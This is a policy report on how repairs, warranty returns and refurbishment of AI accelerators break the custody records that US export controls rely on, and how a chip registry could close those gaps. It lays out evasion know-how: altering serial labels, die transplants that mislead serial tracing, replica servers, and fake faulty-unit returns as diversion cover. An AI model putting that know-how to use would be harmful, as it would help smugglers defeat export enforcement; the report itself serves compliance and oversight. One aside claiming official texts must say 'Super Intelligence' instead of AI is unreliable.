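# Repair, refurbishment and warranty returns of AI chips: where custody is lost and how it could be recorded

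## Why repair interrupts the record of where an AI chip is

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The term covers both the chip and the board or module on which its maker sells it. Most people call it a GPU, after the graphics processors from which the design descends. The United States restricts where companies may send the most powerful accelerators, mainly to keep them out of China. Enforcing these restrictions depends on knowing where each unit is, and most of that knowledge comes from records made around the time of sale, such as invoices, customs filings and data center delivery receipts.

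When an accelerator breaks, a technician removes it from the server and it goes to its maker, the company that built the server, a workshop or a dealer in used equipment. The sales documents do not cover this move, and often a different unit comes back. Nearly all of this traffic is presumably innocent maintenance, but it means that a unit can routinely and legitimately leave its recorded location.

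### From the die to the server

An accelerator's calculating circuits are on a piece of silicon called the die. In a data-center model such as Nvidia's H100, the manufacturer mounts the die beside several stacks of thin memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a common base that connects them. The manufacturer then solders this assembly, called a package, to a circuit board that also carries power regulators and connectors. The board is either a card that slots into an ordinary server or, in larger systems, a flat module. Eight modules typically go onto one baseboard, which goes into a server with its own general-purpose processors, network cards, power supplies and fans. On gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, the memory chips instead sit around the processor on the board, where a skilled repairer can replace them one at a time.

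Faults occur at every layer. Memory cells go bad, solder joints crack after many cycles of heating and cooling, regulators burn out, and coolant leaks. Data center staff rarely repair these faults themselves. They swap the whole module and send the failed one away, and a large fleet produces failed modules regularly. How a repair affects the record depends on the layer at which it happens. Replacing a regulator leaves the same board in the same server, but replacing a module changes the hardware that does an eighth of the server's work while the serial number on the outside of the server stays the same.

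A failed unit can take three routes. In a warranty return, the customer sends it to the supplier under a return material authorization (RMA), the supplier's approval for repair or replacement, and gets back either the repaired unit or another one. In independent repair, the owner pays a workshop that the maker has not authorized. Such workshops in China repair restricted Nvidia chips. In refurbishment, someone repairs and tests a used or failed unit, then puts it back into service or up for sale, and it often ends up with a new owner.

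### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Every controlled good has a classification number. Number 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain them, so a module is still controlled after it is removed from its server. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or for a new use. The last two matter most for repair, because a GPU that fails in Malaysia has already left the United States.

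The US restricted particular chips before it issued a general rule. Nvidia disclosed on 31 August 2022 that the government now required a license for sales of its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China. Chinese buyers had lawfully received A100s before then, but the H100 reached the market in volume only afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its general rule on 7 October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.

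Since a revision in October 2023, the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data-center chip falls under the strictest part of 3A090 if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and the H100 about 15,800.

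In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on chip exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Several conditions apply before the chips leave. For example, an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. The revision kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers to or within China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not include a revision of this policy in its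 list of the main changes BIS made in November.

Before the January change, an H100 had practically no lawful way to reach mainland China. Now one found there might be licensed, so an investigator needs to know its history as well as its location.

The newest control is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that has been in force since 19 November 2026. (An executive order now requires American official texts to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.) BIS added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is there, are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. The rule also formally removed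 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

For a data center in Johor or Singapore, the operator's nationality now determines how much paperwork a new GPU needs. This presumably includes a GPU that replaces a broken one, unless an exception applies. The one that might apply is License Exception RPL, which allows some repairs and one-for-one replacements without an individual license.

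BIS also closed much of an older loophole for remote access. It had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will serve a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H100s) to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also applies when the use changes after the original export. A chip can therefore fall out of compliance without being moved, and even a perfect record of its location would not reveal this.

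### Custody, and what a gap is

Custody means who physically holds a unit, and who is responsible for it, at a given moment. These can be different parties, since a courier may hold a parcel for which the sender is still responsible. A custody gap is a period or hand-over in which no record kept by an accountable party shows where a unit is or who holds it.

For example, an exporter might record an eight-GPU server as delivered to a data center near Kuala Lumpur. One GPU then fails, and a courier takes it away. The server is still where the export papers place it, but those papers still list eight GPUs. Custody of the failed GPU is unbroken if the data center logs its serial number with the courier's tracking number and the repair depot logs the same serial number on arrival, even if no single file holds the full record. If the data center's ticket says only "one GPU, faulty" and the courier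 passes the box to a subcontractor, there is a gap in the custody record from that handover until someone next records the serial number. During that time the GPU may be in transit or already in another country, and the records don't show which.

US rules do little to prevent this. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the license applications and export filings BIS holds show total shipments over time rather than the current stock at a site. The general record-keeping duty does not cover inventory logs. BIS does require such logs, with reports twice a year, from data centers in its Validated End User program, which is for operators it has approved in advance. Elsewhere, an inspector may arrive without a reliable list of what should be in the racks. Once a replacement GPU has arrived near Kuala Lumpur, the filings may add up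 to nine units for a server with eight sockets. That total is the same whether the extra unit is on a repair bench, in a scrap bin or in use in Shenzhen.

A custody gap is different from a theft. Most gaps can occur without theft, although a theft usually creates one. In the Malaysian example, everyone may have acted honestly and merely recorded too little. An operator with good logs can at least report, after a theft, which unit disappeared, when, and who held it last.

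Lawful resale changes a chip's owner, but an invoice that names the buyer, serial number and delivery address keeps the custody record unbroken. Resale does leave the companies best equipped to track the chip with less legal reason to do so. Nvidia sells partly through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro and partly through distributors, who supply a scattered network of smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the maker and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are liable themselves, but American officials have difficulty reaching their records.

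A gap in the record exists when nobody knows which building a chip is in. Losing a delivery form does not create a gap if the GPU is still in its rack and the operator's inventory still lists it. The operator is accountable for the unit and can show where it is, and anyone who doubts this can inspect the label in person.

### Diversion without a gap on paper

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not cover. It can happen without a gap in the paperwork if the records are false, as a recent prosecution illustrates. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million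 worth of export-controlled servers to China. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Earthmade bought restricted servers and sent them to Malaysia and Singapore under documents that named permissible users and destinations (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Lui and his partners then allegedly re-exported them to China without licenses. Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners later admitted to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

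According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by mobile radio, the machines reportedly contained A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 GPUs. The RTX 5090 may not belong on this list, because it went on sale only in January 2025, after the period that Kovar reports.

None of these accounts involves a repair. The smugglers declared an acceptable customer in a country where BIS did not then require the license it requires now, and shipped onward. Another 2026 indictment, of three men affiliated with Super Micro, alleges a more elaborate deception. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation, the conspirators set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already in China. Inspectors who only compared the stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong. Better repair records would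 therefore be at most a partial remedy for smuggling, because smugglers have had other methods that leave the records looking complete.

The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy a little over a thousand servers, or about 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. This estimate extrapolates from a single order, and the true mix of machines was probably more varied. But a fleet of anything like that size will have had failures since 2024, and its operators cannot easily send a failed H100 to Nvidia from a Chinese address and say truthfully how they got it.

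Repair could reveal smuggled chips in two ways. A warranty claim from an address in China could list the serial number of a chip that the maker sold to Malaysia, and a busy repair trade in chips that hardly anyone could lawfully import would itself be evidence that the chips are there. So far, public cases seem to have been traced in other ways. Rajaraman and colleagues discuss the Earthmade case and an August 2025 prosecution over shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. They write that investigators pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, and they mention no repair record.

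The other question is whether repair helps smuggling. Repair without the maker's support could keep smuggled chips working, which raises what buyers will pay for them. Repair could also provide cover for new diversion, if an operator reports a working GPU as faulty, ships it out as a return and collects a replacement. Evidence for one of these mechanisms is not evidence for the other. The answer to both questions may be yes, because a workshop that keeps a smuggled H100 running is also a place where somebody could find it.

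## When a repaired chip still counts as the same chip

An investigator who finds an H100 on a workshop bench must use an identifier to match it to a unit in someone's sales records. An accelerator carries several identifiers, on different parts. It hardly matters which one a record uses while the unit stays intact, but repair can separate those parts.

### The identifiers and the parts they belong to

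| Identifier | Part it belongs to | Who can read it | Power needed | Effect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial label | Board or its cover | Anyone holding the unit | No | Disappears if a repairer replaces the labelled part |
| Stored serial number | Board | Users and administrators of the server | Yes | Changes with the board |
| GPU identifier (UUID) | GPU, exact component unclear | Users of the server | Yes | Changes with the whole unit; uncertain if only the die moves |
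| Server serial number | Server chassis | Anyone at the rack; administrators remotely | Not for the label | Stays with the server when a GPU leaves |
| Identity key for attestation | Die | Nobody can read the secret; server software can request proof of it | Yes | Stays with the die |

According to Nvidia's *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023), a card's printed label and a bar code are on the rear plate, near the bracket that fixes the card in the server. A technician who replaces the plate has to transfer the label, or the card goes back without one.

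The board stores the same number in its InfoROM, a small permanent memory for configuration and state. According to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, this is the board's serial number and matches the tag on it. Users can read it through Nvidia's driver with the monitoring program nvidia-smi. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, which may list the number without using the operating system. Server builders already use these numbers in repairs. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page describes how to find a failed GPU's slot by looking up its serial number in the server's inventory.

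Serial numbers don't always identify a single GPU. Several GPUs can sit on one board and share its number, which is one reason Nvidia recommends other identifiers in the nvidia-smi manual for users who need consistency. Gaming cards may not store a serial number, so an RTX 4090's only one may be on its label. A contributor to *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, looked through output that users had posted online and found that GeForce cards always seemed to show "N/A".

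The UUID is a string of hexadecimal digits in five groups. Nvidia describes it as globally unique and immutable but does not print it on any label, so nobody can read it from an unplugged board. The software also reports a 64-bit "per device identifier". The manual does not specify which component stores either one, so a repairer who moves a die cannot tell from the manual whether the identifiers move with it.

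On some rack systems, nvidia-smi also lists the serial number of the chassis that holds the GPU, along with its slot and tray. These fields describe the GPU's position, so a record that identifies a GPU only as "slot 5 of server X" will still match after someone replaces the GPU in that slot.

People can alter both labels and stored numbers. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly carried serial-number stickers. A number on a screen is not much better evidence, because the reader has to trust the server that displays it. When Nvidia calls a number immutable, it presumably means that ordinary software cannot change it, which does little to stop someone who has the board in a workshop.

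### How attestation works

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. The chip signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key.

Most of what outsiders know about Nvidia's version comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), in which Gu, Stephen and colleagues studied the H100 by combining Nvidia's scattered publications and patents with experiments on the open-source part of its driver. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses, which are circuit elements that permanently hold a setting. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use the key. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* likewise describes a separate key for every H100 and a certificate from Nvidia for the matching public key. Nvidia says in a developer post on the H100 that the hardware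 behind this scheme is on the die itself.

A check has four steps:

1. *Challenge.* The verifier, which is the software doing the checking, picks a random number that it has never used before (a nonce) and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
2. *Signed response.* The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and a set of measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, a working key that it derives at start-up. The permanent identity key signs the certificate for this working key.
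3. *Check against the maker's certificate.* The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key through the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. *Comparison of measurements.* The verifier checks the fingerprints against reference values that Nvidia supplies for the installed driver and firmware.

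The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a data center could save one good response and keep presenting it after the GPU had left.

A successful check proves that a die holding this key was running and reachable when the challenge arrived, with firmware that Nvidia recognises. It does not show where the die is or who owns it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of an attestation result, includes the hardware model, an entity identifier, software versions and security settings, but no location or owner. The response travels over a network, so a GPU in Shenzhen can answer the challenge as correctly as one near Kuala Lumpur, although some proposals would use the response delay to estimate distance. The list also omits the board's serial number, so the key can be matched to the board's label only if someone has recorded the two together.

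The proof also depends on Nvidia's services. Intel's own attestation service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for verification and issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. The proof works only if the GPU's identity key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could make another machine respond as if it were that GPU. Gu and colleagues note that the H100's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe its internal connections. That exclusion may be reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest host, but a registry of smuggled chips would have to account for better-equipped attackers.

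Older chips may not support the procedure. Edgeless Systems describes the H100 as the first AI accelerator with comprehensive confidential-computing features, which protect data in use and include attestation. But Nvidia's list includes a check that the GPU's architecture is Ampere (the A100's generation) or Hopper (the H100's), so it is unclear how fully an A100 can take part. A registry that covers A100s or gaming cards should plan to fall back on serial numbers.

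In switch trays, which connect the GPUs in a rack, Nvidia puts the attestation key in a security chip separate from the switches. Replacing that chip would give the tray a new cryptographic identity even though its switches had not changed.

### Five repairs

**A fan is replaced.** All the identifiers stay the same. Data-center GPUs usually rely on the server's fans, so the GPU can stay in its socket. A gaming card has its own fans, and the main risk is that the repairer throws away the label with the old cover. The record should show that the same unit is back in service, along with the date, the part and the repairer. If the card left the building, the record should also include the hand-overs in both directions.

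Replacing a memory chip on a gaming card leaves every identifier in place. On an H100, the memory is inside the package, so a workshop that cannot rework the package would have to replace all of it, including the die. The board would keep its label and, unless someone rewrote it, its stored serial number, but the new die would have a different identity key. An entry reading "Memory fault repaired, same serial number" would then be accurate for the board but would wrongly imply that the chip was the same. The record should therefore show whether the repairer replaced memory chips or the whole package.

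Nvidia can also deal with bad memory on some Hopper GPUs without replacing anything. Its diagnostics permanently switch off the faulty memory channel by programming fuses, and the customer can keep using the GPU instead of returning it. This changes the measurements that a verifier checks. According to Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory*, drivers before version r550.127.05 did not recognise the change, so attestation could fail on GPUs that were working normally, even though the die and its identity key were the same. A registry should therefore record "same key, different measurements" separately from "different key", so that a memory repair is not mistaken for a chip swap.

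**A working die is moved to another board.** Suppose board A is damaged, and a repairer moves its die, still in its package, to board B. Nvidia does not appear to document this case, but most of the outcome follows from its definitions. Board B keeps its own label and stored serial number, and the identity key moves with the die. The UUID could follow either the die or the board. Board B's InfoROM holds a running-time counter, so the repaired unit may show board B's hours even if the die has run for much longer.

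The processor from unit A is now running under unit B's serial number, so anyone following serial numbers would wrongly conclude that A had failed and B was running. If a smuggler had brought A into China and someone had lawfully sold B there before the controls, an investigator who traced the serial number would find the wrong sale. The record should link the die's identity key to board B from the date of the move, and list board A as having no die.

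**The customer receives a different unit.** Only the server's serial number and the slot stay the same. The replacement has its own label, stored number, UUID and identity key, even if it is the same model and does the same work. The exchange can easily go unnoticed if the inventory system overwrites the old serial number in the slot's entry, which leaves the failed GPU with no entry. The record should keep a separate history for each unit and link the two. The failed unit's history continues with who received it and when, and the replacement's history starts with its source. In the Kuala Lumpur example, this would account for the ninth GPU.

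**The die is dead and cannot respond.** The printed label remains, but it does not reliably identify the die. The identity key may still be physically present in the fuses, but the GPU can no longer sign anything with it. Nvidia's software queries for the serial number and UUID return an error when the GPU is inaccessible. A management controller with a separate connection to the board's memory might still read the serial number stored there, but that number identifies the board rather than the die, and someone could have altered it.

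Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide to returning data-center GPUs, asks customers for two log files, one of which includes the output of nvidia-smi. If the GPU is too broken for the tools to run, the customer instead describes the failure and the steps taken to rule out a loose cable or a faulty server. This description may be enough to decide a warranty claim, but it does not establish that the dead die is the one that left the factory on that board. Someone with access to the maker's production records might be able to establish that from markings on the package or a laboratory examination.

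The record for a dead unit should give the serial number on the label, the date of the last successful attestation, and the names of the sender and recipient. It should also state that nobody has verified the identity of the die. Many failed GPUs are not completely dead. One that only produces memory errors can often still respond, so its operator can run a final attestation before removing it.

### Which identifier a registry should follow

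A chip registry, a proposed database linking each chip to its current owner and location, should have one entry per die and use the identity key to tell dies apart. It needs only the public half of the key, which is in the certificate. Each entry should also list the serial numbers of the board and server, with dates, because both can change during the die's life. The registry should track the die because the export rules measure processing performance, which the die supplies, so a controlled processor remains the same one after its board or fan is replaced.

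The registry should use the permanent identity key, not the attestation key. A draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes shared hardware specifications, explains that if a device derives a key from its firmware or configuration, the key changes when they do. The certificate for the old key then stops working until someone restores the previous state. An ordinary update could therefore make a registered GPU appear to be missing. Contributors from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom wrote the draft.

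The same draft lets a data center add its own certificate to a device alongside the maker's. A GPU could then carry evidence that a particular operator once enrolled it, but not that the operator still has it.

Serial numbers are still needed for everyday work because a courier or customs officer cannot request an attestation from a boxed GPU. On-site inspections also start from serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check them on a random sample of chips, examine the labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment runs. With both numbers on file, an inspector could compare a label with a fresh attestation. A mismatch might mean a die transplant, a package replacement or a false label, and the repair record should show which. Without a repair record, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

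Dead units remain the unsolved problem. A registry could treat every report of a dead chip as provisional, since a later valid response from the same key would show that the die still worked (or that someone had extracted its key). Nvidia's attestation results already include a warning for certificates that the company has revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD", so Nvidia could presumably flag a GPU that a customer had reported dead. But this would catch only GPUs whose new owners requested attestation, and someone running a smuggled chip has a strong reason to avoid doing so.

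Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware checks should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to make it impossible. For a dead GPU, the physical evidence could be a numbered seal and photographs taken before the unit leaves the rack. The depot that receives it would then know whether anyone had opened the unit since it was sealed, but not which die was inside when it was sealed.

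## Who holds a chip during a warranty return or refurbishment

Suppose one H100 module fails in the eight-GPU server near Kuala Lumpur, which the data center's operator bought through a reseller. The return may involve the operator, the reseller, the server builder, Nvidia, couriers and perhaps a repair contractor. Each company keeps its own records, mainly to settle who pays for what. Their published terms do not describe a record that they all share.

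### Which company takes the GPU back

Nvidia made the module but will probably not accept it directly from the operator. Under its *GPU Expert Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), Nvidia helps to find the fault, but if the fault is in the GPU, the customer "must process an RMA through the respective OEM" (original equipment manufacturer), which here is the server builder. *GPU Expert Support Covered Products* (2025) limits this help to the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in module form and to the GB200 and GB300, and excludes GPUs on plug-in cards.

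A larger support contract, Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), has replacement terms that cover only networking hardware, such as switches and network adapters. It requires Nvidia to ship a replacement by the next business day after approving the return, and it sets a deadline for sending back the failed part. For GPUs, it repeats the rule that the return goes through the server builder.

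Nvidia takes back DGX machines, which are complete servers it sells under its own brand. Every new DGX system comes with three years of support, according to Nvidia's March 2026 datasheet. Gaming cards have the weakest cover. The warranty on Nvidia's own-brand GeForce cards, including its version of the RTX 4090, becomes void if the owner uses the card in a data center.

| Hardware | Who handles the return | Which unit moves first | Deadline for the failed unit |
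|---|---|---|---|
| GPU module in another company's server | Server builder | Depends on the builder | Depends on the builder |
| Nvidia DGX system | Nvidia or its agent | Replacement may ship first | With the carrier within 10 days of the replacement's delivery |
| Nvidia networking hardware with a support contract | Nvidia or its agent | Replacement may ship first | With the carrier within 10 days of the replacement's delivery |
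| Nvidia networking hardware with only the basic warranty | Nvidia | Failed unit, normally | None needed, since Nvidia waits for it |
| Nvidia-brand gaming card | Nvidia | Terms set no order | Terms set no deadline |

The builder's terms therefore matter most for the server near Kuala Lumpur, and they vary by builder. Supermicro may send a replacement in advance if the customer first obtains a return number. Under ASUS's *RMA Service*, ASUS decides after remote troubleshooting whether to send a replacement in advance. MiTAC's *General Warranty* offers advance replacement as a premium service for complete configured servers. Customers who buy only motherboards, small cards or partly built systems get a replacement after MiTAC receives the failed part.

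### The return, step by step

The table below follows a failed GPU through an advance replacement. It combines several companies' terms and practices, so no single return will match every entry. The ownership column is partly inference, because the terms give little detail about when title to the failed unit passes.

| Step | Who holds the failed GPU | Who owns it | Records | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
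| Diagnosis | Operator | Operator | Log files, test results | Operator |
| Support case | Operator | Operator | Case number, contact person, description of the fault | Operator; Nvidia or the builder; sometimes the reseller |
| Entitlement check | Operator | Operator | Company, contract dates, product, often a serial number | Operator; Nvidia or the builder |
| Approval | Operator | Operator | Return number, part, quantity, addresses | Operator and builder |
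| Replacement arrives | Operator, which now has both units | Operator | Delivery record, return deadline | Operator, builder and courier |
| Failed unit ships | Courier | Unclear | Tracking number, return number | Operator, builder and courier |
| Depot tests it | Builder, a contractor or Nvidia | Probably the builder or Nvidia; the operator if the unit is coming back | Date of receipt, test findings | The depot's company; the operator may get a summary |
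| Final outcome | Stockroom, scrap firm or another customer | Whoever accepted it | Entry for repair, stock or scrap | Usually only the company that made the entry |

**Diagnosis.** At first, nobody outside the building knows about the fault. A technician reads the error logs, reseats the GPU and usually swaps parts to find out whether the GPU or the server has failed. Nvidia's 2023 return guide recommends trying a good board in the same slot and the suspect board in a different system. Exxact, a server builder in California, often asks for such a test before it approves an A100 return. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure*, a summary of 652 support tickets, cites more than 200 in which a motherboard, power supply or other part made the GPU look dead.

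A technician can move a GPU to a second server for testing before its return has begun. If the technician doesn't log the test, the inventory may still show the GPU in the first server when someone removes it from the second. Guides to plug-in cards recommend this test. Moving a flat module between baseboards is more work, so operators presumably do it less often.

**Support case.** The operator now contacts Nvidia or the builder, which creates the first record outside the data center. Nvidia gives every case a number and links it to the customer's contract, according to its support guide. An operator that pays for Nvidia's troubleshooting may have two cases for one fault, because Nvidia's case can establish that the GPU is defective but only the builder's case leads to a replacement. The authorized reseller that sold the support may also see some of this information, since Nvidia's terms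 allow it to share registration and service information with that reseller.

**Entitlement check.** An entitlement is the customer's right to support under a particular contract. Nvidia's record of it includes the start and end dates, an activation key, the account, the product and, in the guide's words, the "serial number when applicable". The company that bought the support holds the entitlement and cannot transfer it. Support ends when the product passes to another party.

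This rule gives the original buyer a reason to identify itself accurately, but a company that buys the same GPU second-hand has no entitlement that could be checked. If the operator near Kuala Lumpur sold its server to a firm in Penang, the entitlement record would still name the operator. Nvidia would learn of the sale only if one of the two companies reported it or a later claim revealed it.

Builders ask for similar evidence. According to Exxact's *RMA Workflow*, which summarises 2,748 tickets, staff repeatedly need the serial number, delivery and return addresses, contact details and warranty status before a return can start. Exxact's *A100* states that a strong claim for an A100 usually includes the correct physical serial number or an Exxact purchase reference. The purchase reference is less useful for tracking custody because it may cover dozens of GPUs.

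MiTAC's standard warranty covers only the components that were in the system when MiTAC shipped it. To apply that rule, a builder needs a list of the parts in each server, ideally with serial numbers. Such a list is probably the best existing link between a GPU and the server it came in. The list goes out of date with the first replacement unless the builder adds the new unit.

Nvidia starts a return only after a support engineer has confirmed that the customer is entitled to it and needs it. The return number identifies the transaction, so the paperwork should also identify the unit. Exxact's return policy gives the customer 15 days to get the part to Exxact, which may reject a delivery if the part or quantity differs from the form. Rejecting mismatched deliveries is a useful check on custody, but if the form gives only a model name, a customer could return a different H100.

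The same policy rejects parts with "foreign stickers/labels". Exxact presumably wants to keep out parts that another company has sold or serviced, but a data center's asset tag or a numbered tamper seal on the GPU might also break the rule. An operator that wanted to seal a failed GPU before sending it to Exxact would need to put the seal on an inner bag or get an exception.

### What Nvidia knows about the address

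Nvidia collects addresses from customers, who have to keep them reasonably accurate if they want support. Its 2025 terms make customers responsible for registering covered products, including the installation address "as applicable", and Nvidia need not support customers who fail to register. Under its support guide, customers must also notify Nvidia when they move equipment.

The relocation rule appears in an Nvidia guide that is non-binding, according to its introduction. Among the binding terms, Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) require notice of a move only from customers who pay for replacement within four hours. If Nvidia cannot offer that service at the new site, the customer gets the best level available there. If it can, returns may be slower for up to four weeks. These provisions help Nvidia keep spare parts near its customers. A customer that has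 moved a DGX somewhere it shouldn't be loses little by not telling Nvidia, at least until the system needs repair.

A buyer of a DGX with more than four GPUs must buy installation, so a technician from Nvidia or one of its partners will often have seen the machine at its first address. But if the buyer doesn't schedule the visit within six months of shipment, Nvidia treats the installation as complete. Nvidia also limits technical support to four named people at the customer, whom an investigator could contact.

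### When the replacement arrives first

Advance replacement exists because an idle eight-GPU server is expensive. Under the DGX terms, Nvidia ships the new part within one business day of approving the return, with a box and label for the failed one. The customer has ten days from delivery to hand the failed part to the carrier. If the customer misses that deadline, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and invoices the customer at the current list price. Nvidia can extend the deadline in writing or waive the return.

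A customer meets the ten-day deadline by handing the failed part to the carrier within that period, and the terms set no date by which it must arrive. Supermicro requires the defective unit to reach it within 30 calendar days of the replacement's shipment, so its limit includes transit in both directions. Intel offers advance replacement to select customers and asks for the defective product within 30 days of the new one's delivery. Supermicro's rule is better for tracking because a missing parcel becomes an overdue return.

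These deadlines protect the supplier's money. An operator that keeps a failed DGX part and pays the invoice has settled its debt, and the contract doesn't require it to say where the part is. US export rules may separately require it to return or destroy the replaced unit. ASUS also warns of extra charges for customers who don't return defective parts. Nvidia's one stronger sanction is to stop providing DGX services to a customer that fails to return parts.

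A GPU return can also involve more than one GPU. Nvidia decides whether a DGX return covers a part or the whole product, and its DGX A100 manual does not list GPUs among the parts customers can replace themselves. In *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked about a single bad GPU. One contributor replied that when the entire GPU tray fails, Nvidia sends a replacement, a technician installs it, and the faulty tray goes back by prepaid parcel. A tray holds several GPUs, so if Nvidia exchanged a whole tray because of one faulty GPU, working GPUs would leave the data center with the broken one, possibly under a single return number.

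Even careful suppliers make mistakes with these exchanges. Exxact's *Incorrect Hardware Shipped* describes cases that staff could close only after the customer returned a wrong part or a duplicate shipment. In one GPU case, Exxact's replacement card also appeared to fail, and staff traced the fault to the server. A single failure can therefore lead to three or more cards being shipped.

### What happens to the failed unit

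The failed GPU from Kuala Lumpur may pass through several companies. In Exxact's tickets, many successful returns depended on ASUS, Supermicro or another supplier handling the part. If the operator had bought its server from Exxact, and Exxact had built it around a Supermicro system, the GPU might go from the operator to Exxact, then to Supermicro, then to Nvidia. With a courier on each leg, it would change hands six times. Each company would probably issue its own return number, so tracing the GPU would mean matching three sets of records by serial number.

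The depot first tests the GPU and may find that it works. Exxact returned some A100s that customers had believed were faulty, instead of replacing them, because they passed its stress tests. Exxact's *No Trouble Found RMA* recommends telling the customer which machine staff used for the test, how long it ran and what the result was. These notes could also serve as custody evidence, since they show that a working GPU was in a particular building on a particular date. Exxact advises closing a case only once the outcome is clear, for example after it has received the failed part or issued a credit. The same summary describes this as the practice in the "cleanest cases", which implies that other cases don't always follow it.

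If the GPU is defective, the company holding it can repair it, strip it for parts or scrap it. The public terms don't specify how Nvidia and the builders divide this work for data-center modules, and they don't require anyone to tell the operator what happened to its old unit.

Sometimes the customer keeps the failed unit. Banks, government agencies and other customers may refuse to hand over a part that could contain sensitive data. Nvidia therefore sells DGX and networking customers a service that lets them keep "eligible components" during a return, according to its *Value Add Support Services*. One version covers only solid-state drives. The other, according to Nvidia's *Media Retention Services* (2023), lets customers keep defective media "in all components within the covered system" and is available for the DGX A100 and H100.

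It is unclear whether this includes a whole GPU module. A GPU's main memory loses its contents without power, so there is less security reason to keep a failed GPU than a failed drive. But Nvidia gives data in "system memory" as the reason for the service, and its 2026 datasheet refers to customers retaining "products". At least some failed DGX parts therefore stay with customers under a paid arrangement, and these may include GPUs. Nvidia would know that it had not received the part back, but its terms do not require the customer to report what happens to it later.

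### Replacement pools and refurbishers

The GPU that the operator receives may be a repaired return. Nvidia's DGX terms allow it to use "new or refurbished parts or units", and its warranties for gaming and workstation cards allow the same. Supermicro may use a refurbished product or component if it cannot supply the original part from stock within 30 days.

A replacement pool is the stock from which a supplier fills such claims. A depot repairs and tests a failed unit, then adds it to the pool. When another customer reports a failure, the supplier ships that unit instead of waiting to repair the customer's own. This is quicker, but it separates the unit from its first buyer. The H100 that failed near Kuala Lumpur could go to a customer in Japan six months later, and the Malaysian operator could receive a module that once ran in Texas.

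Nvidia's terms would permit such an exchange for a DGX, subject to export law, but they do not show how often repaired GPUs cross borders. Nvidia says more than 50 service centers support its fastest replacement service, but not which of them stock or repair GPUs. Nvidia can presumably follow a serial number through its own pool. If so, there is strictly no custody gap, but an outside investigator starting from the original invoice would still look for that H100 in Malaysia.

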